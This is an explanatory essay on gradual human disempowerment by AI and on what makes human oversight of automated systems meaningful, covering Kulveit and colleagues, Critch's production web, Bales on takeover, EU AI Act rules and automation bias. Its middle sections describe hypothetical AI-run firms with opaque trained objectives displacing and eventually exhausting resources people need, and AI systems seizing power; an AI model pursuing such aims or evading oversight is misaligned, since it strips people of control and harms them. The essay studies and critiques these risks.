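*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society even if every AI system stayed within its permissions, did what its operator asked and stopped on command. Companies, governments and audiences would replace people with AI one task at a time, because the AI did each task better or more cheaply. Gradual disempowerment is the resulting loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states, and it requires neither a plot by machines nor a sudden jump in what they can do.

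The argument consists of six claims:

1. People take part in large systems, such as governments and economies, that shape everyone's future. These systems are fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. Two things keep the systems aligned: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
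3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

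Most of the argument rests on the idea that institutions stay aligned with people because they rely on them. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and obey most laws without being forced. Companies need workers and customers, and songs, religions and political movements need people to give them attention and pass them on. This gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. A health minister who never thinks about nurses' rights still has to keep enough nurses at work. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, and they think people underrate it because nobody has ever lived without it.

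### What economies, cultures and states need from people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of output pays for labour, a share that has changed little in over a century. Most people can spend because they work. Someone buys a cup of coffee with her wages, and farmers, drivers and baristas supply it to earn theirs. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI may be able to do that other work too. Firms would then have less reason to pay workers, and less reason to make things for people with little to spend.

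A firm that keeps its staff may lose to rivals whose AI works all night and can be copied for the price of computing power. Expectations can speed up the replacement of workers. If students think that AI will do accountancy in ten years, fewer of them will train as accountants, and firms will then need AI to do the work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks. For example, if people received all of a country's income today, and their income grew by 2 per cent a year while the economy grew by 10 per cent, after 30 years they would earn 1.8 times as much but receive only about a tenth of the total. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

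Beliefs, stories and customs compete to spread, and until now they have all needed people to adopt them and pass them on. A good recipe spreads because it feeds people well. An ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can create, select and pass on cultural material, a harmful idea could survive without many human followers.

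The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of later models' training data. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small. The example is also weaker evidence than they need, because people did much to spread the persona.

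People could remain creative and still lose cultural influence. Many Indigenous peoples in North America now have better tools for making art and a wider audience for it, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture as a whole could become similarly marginal if AI systems produced and consumed most culture.

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers helped make state institutions more responsive. Even a dictator needs police officers who obey, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. An automated force would remove that check, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began. AI might also draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens could not use them without AI. People might welcome such a state at first, since it could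 offer less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

### How one change speeds up the others

People usually expect the three systems to keep one another in check. Governments regulate markets, for example, and public opinion restrains governments. But the same connections can spread harm. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking.

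Suppose a company replaces half its staff with AI and its profits rise. It spends some of the money on lobbying against limits on automation and some on advertisements that make AI seem friendly. Legislators weaken the rules, customers grow more comfortable with AI, and the company replaces more staff. People who love an AI companion may also vote against restrictions on it, and the government may hesitate to restrain an industry it expects to need against rival countries.

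Attempts to protect people can move the problem elsewhere. A government that taxes AI profits and distributes the revenue protects people's incomes but makes them dependent on the government. If it also regulates AI-made culture, it gains power over what citizens read and watch. Giving citizens more direct control over the government would help with both problems, but it would leave the government more exposed to whoever can manipulate public opinion.

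### A state that lives off automated firms

The source of a state's revenue can change its behaviour, as a hypothetical example shows. A government collects 100 units of revenue a year, and most citizens want a law limiting how much land and water automated firms may use. If the government refuses, some people strike, emigrate or avoid tax, and it loses 20 per cent of the revenue it gets from people. If it passes the law, some firms move abroad, and it loses 10 per cent of the revenue it gets from automated firms.

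| | People pay 80, automated firms pay 20 | People pay 10, automated firms pay 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost by refusing the law | 16 | 2 |
| Revenue lost by passing the law | 2 | 9 |
| Cheaper choice | Pass it | Refuse it |

The cheaper choice changes once people provide less than a third of a government's revenue. This can happen without ministers becoming crueller or machines taking power. Other decisions change too. For example, the taxes that pupils paid as adults used to cover part of the cost of their schooling, but now they cover almost none of it.

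Citizens can still vote, and ministers have a good reason to pass the law if they expect to lose the next election otherwise. But what voters want used to match the treasury's interests, and now it conflicts with them. The firms can also spend money to persuade voters.

The government might share the firms' profits so generously that everybody lives better than before. The government would then no longer depend on people's money, and people would depend on its payments. An official who could delay a family's payment would have power over that family. Kulveit and colleagues regard this reversal of dependence as the main weakness of redistribution as a remedy.

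### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

States funded mainly by oil are the closest existing parallel to societies that no longer need their people. Political scientists call them rentier states because most of their revenue is rent from a resource instead of tax on what citizens earn. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become less responsive to citizens when they do not need their taxes.

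The wider evidence is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, with a parliament that oversees the oil fund. Strong institutions can therefore survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norwegians still pay high taxes and staff the ministries and the army, so Norway is only a partial test of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

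A more basic difficulty is that a society can need people's work and still treat them terribly. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers. In several Gulf states, foreigners do most of the work and have no vote. People's influence comes from being able to withhold something that others need, and enslaved people could do this only at enormous risk. The argument still holds with this correction, because workers whom AI can replace have little to withhold.

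Affection, habit and self-interest can protect people even when nobody needs their labour. Pensioners do little paid work but are among the best-protected groups in many democracies. They vote, their children care about them, and younger voters expect to grow old. So far, though, people whose labour nobody needs have lived in societies that still needed the labour of others.

Researchers also disagree about how well governments serve ordinary people now. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States with opinion surveys. They found that average citizens had almost no independent effect on the outcome after accounting for the preferences of rich citizens and organised interests. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. Kulveit and colleagues claim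 only that existing institutions satisfy people to some degree, not that they are just. If average citizens get their way mostly because richer people want the same things, that satisfaction may be easy to lose.

### What owners, voters and AI advisers could do

The strongest objection to the claim that societies will become less answerable to people as they rely less on human labour is that people may lose their jobs to AI but keep their legal power. If they own the automated firms through shares and pension funds, the firms should work for them, since even a fully automated firm can do what its shareholders want. People without shares can vote to tax those who have them.

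In reply, Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI-run business may be too fast and complicated for owners to oversee. They also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who observes that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. That power went to other people, and many landed families stayed rich, so the comparison is less alarming than it sounds. A more serious problem is that ownership depends on a government to enforce it. If officials no longer need shareholders any more than they need workers, shareholders' legal rights protect them only as long as officials choose to respect those rights.

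Wide ownership is therefore a partial safeguard. It gives people an income and a formal right to direct firms, but it does not protect those who own nothing. Owners also need enough understanding to notice when managers, human or artificial, stop following instructions.

AI could also make citizens more effective. An AI adviser could read every bill, find the clause that affects a particular bakery and help the baker object before the vote. Bakers cannot currently afford to pay people to do this, as large companies can. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and keep up with automated negotiations.

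AI can also help people resist harmful incentives, which is a good reply to the claim that it will mostly amplify them. The result depends on who gains more. If AI makes both a company's lobbyists and a citizens' group ten times as productive, the balance between them may not change. Citizens who had no lobbyists before may gain a great deal, provided their AI adviser works for them and not for its supplier.

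### Pressure that nobody directs

Dafoe's account of competition explains why a country or company may feel unable to refuse a useful technology. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) develops the related idea of a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, he catches up later, and it hardly matters who walks in front. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else.

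Critch then imagines a "production web" of automated companies. Managers start using software that recommends business decisions, and soon the software makes the decisions itself. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated ones trade with one another in materials, construction and energy until they no longer need suppliers run by people. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, people depend on the companies to survive. Eventually the companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

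The story has three versions. In one, companies automate management first, and in another they start with engineering. In the third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business, so strict countries have to relax theirs. All three end in extinction because each involves the same competition to produce more.

This helps explain why shutting down one dangerous company or correcting one model might achieve little, since another would take its place. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making individual AI systems safer. But three invented stories with the same ending do not show that the real process is robust. The stories also rely on companies having opaque objectives, produced by training, that do not match what people want. Kulveit and colleagues do not need this premise, because their argument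 would hold even if every AI system followed its instructions.

People can sometimes restrain competition. Factory owners once hired children because their rivals did, and laws that applied to all of them ended the practice in many countries. Such rules work best when everyone can see who breaks them and breaking them brings little advantage. Critch also mentions research showing that rivals have sometimes competed to raise safety standards.

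Limits on AI may be hard to maintain, since much of its use is hard to see and its benefits could be very large. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies will try harder to get round limits that cost them more profit. If only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. This political prediction is plausible, but the same reasoning would have led people to expect that child labour could never end.

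### Noticing in time

Even if misalignment spreads from one system to another, people may notice and correct it long before a catastrophe. Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, argued in a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* that society shapes how far AI can go. Georgia Tech, his university, quotes him as saying that people alarmed by AI focus on its mechanisms and are "not very good at placing it into a social and historical context". He was responding to fears of an all-powerful, autonomous superintelligence, but his point is also relevant to slower dangers. If people decide how AI is used in each field, they can change those decisions if the results are bad.

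Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. In their account, societies slide towards disaster without strikes, mass movements or serious political conflict, which he considers unlikely. People also react to what they expect. Depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and voters who expect AI to take their jobs may act years before it could.

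Kulveit and colleagues use the tobacco industry as an example of economic power corrupting other systems, but its history supports this criticism because it also shows those systems recovering. The industry's campaign worked for decades, but researchers established that smoking kills, people sued, and governments restricted advertising and raised taxes. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with about 12 per cent in 2022.

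They do consider whether people would notice. They answer that disempowerment could come with growth and good services, so there might be no obvious harm to react to. They add that it weakens the means of correction while people are still making up their minds. The tobacco companies never ran the courts or the health ministries, but if AI firms supplied the software for both, and the news as well, they would be harder to correct.

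Jedlička is right to take resistance into account, but resistance doesn't always succeed. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social break that people's expectations could cause. In such a break, mass protests might produce sensible laws, or they might persuade a frightened government to automate its police sooner.

### Comfortable people without a say

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three kinds of loss that the word "disempowerment" can refer to. He wrote about AI systems that seize power and set aside gradual disempowerment, but his distinctions also fit a state funded by automated firms.

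| Form | What happens to people | In the state that lives off automated firms |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Someone else has illegitimate power over what they do | Whoever runs the payments can silence critics by withholding money |
| Incapacitation | They lose the ability to build a good life | Payments no longer cover food and housing |
| Disenfranchisement | They lose influence over the direction of civilisation | They live well, but no vote changes what the firms do |

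Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources and living well while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. They could still run their own lives but would have no say in most of what civilisation did. He leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment. The case helps separate two worries that Kulveit and colleagues treat as stages of one process. Relative disempowerment is close to disenfranchisement, and absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation. Evidence that people are getting richer is relevant to incapacitation but much less so to disenfranchisement.

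Bales also shows how much an argument about takeover has to assume. AI systems with limited goals would have little reason to seize everything, although he notes that very many of them could together use up what people need. The argument must also assume that systems are strong enough to control people but still have something to gain from human labour or to fear from human anger. Even then, trade might serve them better than force. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is unsettled.

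Bales argues that AI has less reason to dominate people once they are of no use to it, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that people are in danger once they are of no use, because that removes the reason to look after them. Doubts about whether AI will seek power therefore weaken the takeover argument much more than the gradual one.

### What anyone can measure now

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of human influence but do not report results. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest estimating how much widely read material comes mainly from AI, and tracking the complexity of legislation and the use of AI in courts and policymaking.

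These measures would show where AI is doing more of the work, but not always where people are losing influence. A country's laws can become more complicated for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI drafts a company's budget and the directors understand and amend it, they may have more control than before. As automation grows, repeating Gilens and Page's comparison of public opinion with policy would be a more direct test. It would support the argument if governments became less responsive to average citizens in the countries that automated most, and count heavily against it if responsiveness held steady even as labour's share of income fell sharply.

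Evidence so far shows no general displacement of workers. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI with official records. They found no significant effect on pay or hours two years after the release of ChatGPT, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. The same year, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University found in American payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen relative to that of other workers. These results are compatible, because a company can stop hiring juniors without cutting anyone's pay.

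Good wages would not rule out gradual disempowerment. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. The warning is fair, but it makes the argument hard to test, because supporters can treat both rising and falling wages as consistent with it.

Delegation to AI has grown faster than unemployment in at least one company, Anthropic, where the share of research led by Claude rose steeply in 2026. But an AI company is an unusual employer, so this is weak evidence about hospitals or ministries.

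The wider literature gives reason for caution. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large academic journal databases for work on existential risk from AI. They found 233 entries and read the 81 that remained after removing duplicates and papers that did not fit. They describe a field full of "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Many papers compared AI with humans using games and benchmarks, or assumed that machines would become conscious. Others calculated probabilities for events that nobody knows how to predict. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, companies and politics that any AI future depends on.

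Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024, a few months before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, so their review does not assess it. Their complaint about missing economics and politics would not apply to it, since these are its main subject, but their complaint about evidence partly applies. *Position*, the version that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) published at a leading machine-learning conference, is a position paper, a format for defending a view. It relies mostly on historical parallels and reasoning about incentives. Critch has gone further and put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result at 50 per cent, with most of the danger between 2030 and 2040, though no data on past societies could justify such an exact figure.

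The review has limits too. At least two of its three authors read each paper, but they mostly describe how common a fault was with words such as "many" rather than counts. They left out books, blogs and unreviewed papers, where much of this debate takes place. Weak evidence for a danger also doesn't show that the danger is absent.

### What would make the loss irreversible

Many terrible governments have fallen. Kulveit and colleagues think one reason is that even the worst of them needed people, so people kept some influence, and a system that could not meet their basic needs eventually collapsed. If governments no longer needed people, the loss of human influence would be irreversible.

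Several things would have to change at once for societies to stop being answerable to people they no longer need. Machines would have to do the essential work, so that strikes had no effect, and security forces would have to be able to suppress protest without soldiers or police who might refuse orders. People's food, medicine and electricity would have to come through the same automated systems, so that switching them off would hurt people first. Such dependence is an extreme form of lock-in, because leaving would kill people as well as cost money. Finally, people would have to have lost control in every powerful country, since a country where they kept it might help the others or show them another way to live.

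Any one of these changes might be reversible. People can relearn lost skills, for example, if they have a few years and a government that wants them to. But each change may remove the means of undoing another. Citizens who know how to repair the power grid might not be allowed to work on it, and a government that would allow the repairs might find that nobody knows how to make them.

Timing would then decide whether noticing the problem was enough. Suppose people start with 100 units of bargaining power and lose 10 per cent of it a year as AI replaces them. Taking back control would cost 20 units at first, but this rises by 10 per cent a year as more services come to depend on AI. After *t* years, people can still take back control if

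**100 × 0.9^t ≥ 20 × 1.1^t**

In this example, a society could correct the problem until year 8. Recognising it in year 5 would leave time to act, but waiting for unmistakable harm in year 12 would be too late. Halving the rate at which people lose bargaining power would give them only two more years, because taking back control would keep getting harder. The numbers are invented, and bargaining power has no unit, but the example shows how Mueller could be right that people correct their mistakes and still be wrong about this one.

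Kulveit and colleagues would call it an existential catastrophe if humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its own ends, even if everyone lived comfortably. Whether they are right depends on how much control is worth apart from its results. Someone who cares only about welfare might give up control in exchange for comfort, but she would then rely on systems that no longer needed to keep her comfortable, and if they stopped doing so, she could not make them start again.

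## What makes human oversight of a single system meaningful

Amazon and OpenAI responded to their incidents partly by adding human checks. Legislators use the same remedy for software that helps decide who gets a job, a benefit payment or a prison sentence. Human oversight means that people monitor a system and have the power to intervene. It can be a formality if they know too little, have too little time or cannot change the outcome.

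### In the loop, on the loop and in command

A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until she approves. She is on the loop if the system acts by itself while she watches and can stop or correct it. She is in command if she decides whether to use the system, what to use it for and when to withdraw it.

A caseworker who must confirm each decision before a benefits payment stops is in the loop. If the software stopped payments by itself and a supervisor watched for unusual patterns, the supervisor would be on the loop. The head of the benefits office, who chose the software and can cancel the contract, is in command.

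Each role has its own weakness. The caseworker may face more decisions than she can consider. The supervisor may be too slow, as anyone watching the agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably have been. The head of the office may never see an individual case and may learn about a fault only from complaints. Organisations can combine the roles to cover these weaknesses, but the name of a role describes only where a person stands in the process, not whether she makes a difference there.

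### Two accounts of what makes oversight meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force but had no detailed theory of what it was. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that someone can be in the loop and do no more than press a button when a light comes on.

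Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On this theory, a person controls an action if it results from a way of deciding that is her own and responds to reasons. Someone lacks this kind of control if he sees that a neighbour in the street needs help but a phobia prevents him from going outside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to people who act through machines, and arrived at two conditions.

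The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, even when circumstances change. In one well-known example, software learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background. It classified its usual pictures correctly but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for it. The same person must understand both. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, even though everyone means well.

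Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists could be under meaningful control on a road with a separate cycle lane, because engineers have removed the situations it would get wrong.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask instead what one overseer needs. They assume that her main purpose is to reduce risk, and conclude that she is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

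- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do what her role requires.

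Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that isn't connected to anything. But unattractive options still count, so a worker who could halt a whole production line has causal power even if she would hate to do so. All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the risk.

### A caseworker with two minutes

Imagine that software in a benefits office proposes to stop a cleaner's housing benefit because her income last month was above the limit. It was above the limit because her employer had underpaid her and then sent three months of back pay at once. A caseworker, who gets through 210 cases in a seven-hour day, has two minutes to confirm or reject the proposed decision. The screen shows her the decision and the cleaner's name and income for the month. If the caseworker rejects the decision, she has to write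 a justification for her manager, who judges her by how many cases she closes.

| Condition | What happens in the benefits office | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Rejecting the decision really does keep the payment going, but writing the justification takes the time of several other cases | Yes, at a cost |
| Epistemic access | The screen does not show the back pay, and she has no time to look for it | No |
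| Self-control | She is free to press either button, but few people could concentrate on 210 such screens | Weakly |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to be fair to claimants, but her manager rewards speed | Doubtful |
| Tracking | The software responds to one month's income and not to whether the cleaner can pay her rent | No |
| Tracing | The caseworker expects blame but does not understand the software, while its makers understand it but consider the decision the office's business | No, unless someone else meets both parts |

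The caseworker has the legal authority to save the cleaner's benefit, but she will almost certainly not use it because the office has organised her work so that she can't find out about the back pay. A better button would not give her that information.

The two accounts can also conflict. If the head of the office understood the software and accepted responsibility for its decisions, the tracing condition would hold even if the caseworker's confirmation was worthless. This is a strength of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, because a simple, well-tested program might not need anyone to confirm each decision. Sterz and colleagues' account is better for deciding whether a particular job is worth having.

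Tracking depends heavily on whose reasons count as relevant. If the head of the office knows about the problem with back pay and leaves it alone because it saves money, the software is doing what he wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case in which a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war, and they conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control. They accept that such control is not enough to make a system good. It is also not enough for stewardship, since the head of the office may fully control software that harms the people who depend on it.

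### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must be in proportion to the risk and to how independently the system acts. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

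- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this list concerns epistemic access and causal power. The item about relying too much on the output also bears on self-control, but none of it concerns what overseers want or how much work they have. Article 14 mainly addresses the companies that supply the software. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisations that use it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A benefits office could argue that a caseworker with a course certificate, a manual and a reject button satisfies both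 articles. A claimant's lawyer could answer that nobody can effectively oversee a decision in two minutes. The articles set no minimum time, so a court might have to settle the question.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where applying it would be disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in these settings.

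These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the benefits software, as 2 December 2027. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain systems used by public authorities, so an office already running its software when the duties begin may have almost three more years to comply.

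The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a reasonable ground for some delay, since a company can't easily prove that oversight is effective without an agreed test. But public authorities are already using such software, and claimants bear the risk during the delay.

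Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people some protection by restricting significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities have said that an office cannot avoid this rule by having a caseworker confirm every decision as a token gesture. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

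### Can people do what the policies ask?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) tests the assumption behind such laws. It compares the role that 41 policy documents from around the world give people in overseeing government algorithms with research on how people use algorithms. Twenty-three of the documents were passed or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of American software that score people's risk. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

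He found little support for any of the three approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion often makes decisions worse, because people are bad at telling which of an algorithm's outputs are wrong. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. As for meaningful involvement, in several experiments, explaining an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

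Green also argues that such policies do harm, because they make bad software seem safe enough to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the program. Green replies that such a program is useless unless it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so. This is slightly too simple, since a second opinion can change some decisions without determining any. But he is right that a judge's discretion is a poor reason to accept a program whose accuracy the court doubted.

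Green's survey of policies is more systematic than his survey of the evidence. He writes that the vast majority of research counts against human oversight, but he does not tally the studies. He also reports an exception, in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He wrote before chatbots and AI agents were widely used.

Much of the research he relies on concerns automation bias, people's tendency to accept what an automated system tells them instead of looking for information themselves. It can lead to errors of omission, as when a caseworker misses an underpayment because the software did not flag it, and errors of commission, as when she stops a payment although a payslip in the file shows that she shouldn't. Experts are susceptible too, and training reduces the bias but does not remove it.

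Automation bias is partly a sensible response to software that is usually right. If the benefits software is right 95 per cent of the time, it makes about ten mistakes in the caseworker's 210 cases. If she confirmed everything, she would be right just as often, and her manager would see a fast and accurate employee. If nothing bad follows for a while, she learns that checking wastes effort. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called this learned carelessness.

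A newer experiment found the same weakness with language models. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted mistakes in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the other doctors. The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It does show that doctors with recent training failed to correct many of the mistakes.

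People who supervise AI agents have to follow a long series of actions rather than assess a single recommendation. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. They had moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop), which is a reasonable way to save attention for the moments that need it. But Anthropic sells the agent, and its figures measure only how often people stepped in, not how many harmful actions they missed. The evidence on people's reviews of AI-written code has the same gap.

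### Are two heads better than one?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores typically vary. Combining them improved performance where people were better than the AI and worsened it where the AI was better. These findings matter for oversight because people often justify it by saying that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone.

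Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and the agents extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers.

| Comparison | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
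| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of +0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. A *g* of −0.35 means the average result of a person and an AI system working together is better than only about 36 per cent of the results that the better of the two achieves alone. On average, then, people do better with AI than without it, but they often worsen the results of an AI system that is better than they are.

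The second row for 2026 rests on only 171 of the results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and they warn that the second AI model they used for further checks may make the same errors as the first.

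A larger problem is that average scores for accuracy or speed can hide whether oversight prevents serious harm, which is its main purpose. Suppose the benefits software gets 5 of every 100 decisions wrong. The caseworker corrects 2 of them but wrongly overturns 4 of the 95 that were right, so the office makes 7 mistakes instead of 5. By the measure in the experiments, she has made things worse. But if the 2 mistakes she corrected would have made families homeless, and the 4 she added were small overpayments, the office should still want her to review decisions.

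Organisations mostly bring in software for tasks where it does better than their staff. In those tasks, the 2024 analysis found that adding a person lowered performance on average. Anyone who claims that an overseer makes such a system safer therefore needs evidence about the harms the overseer prevents.

### Blame without control

An overseer who prevents nothing can still be useful to the organisation that employs her, because it can blame her. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

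Green describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the police officers who had used it. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. But the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and his colleagues had chosen to use it.

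The officers could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest. In many such cases, both the person overseeing the system and the conditions they work under contribute to the failure. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She could have watched the road, but Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, leaving her alone with the dull job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment.

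Sterz and colleagues' conditions help to separate fair from unfair blame. In their view, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The caseworker could not have known about the back pay, so blaming her for confirming the decision would be unfair. The managers who gave her two minutes could have known what would follow. The British subpostmasters were worse off than the caseworker, because they had to pay for shortfalls shown by an accounting system whose records they could not check.

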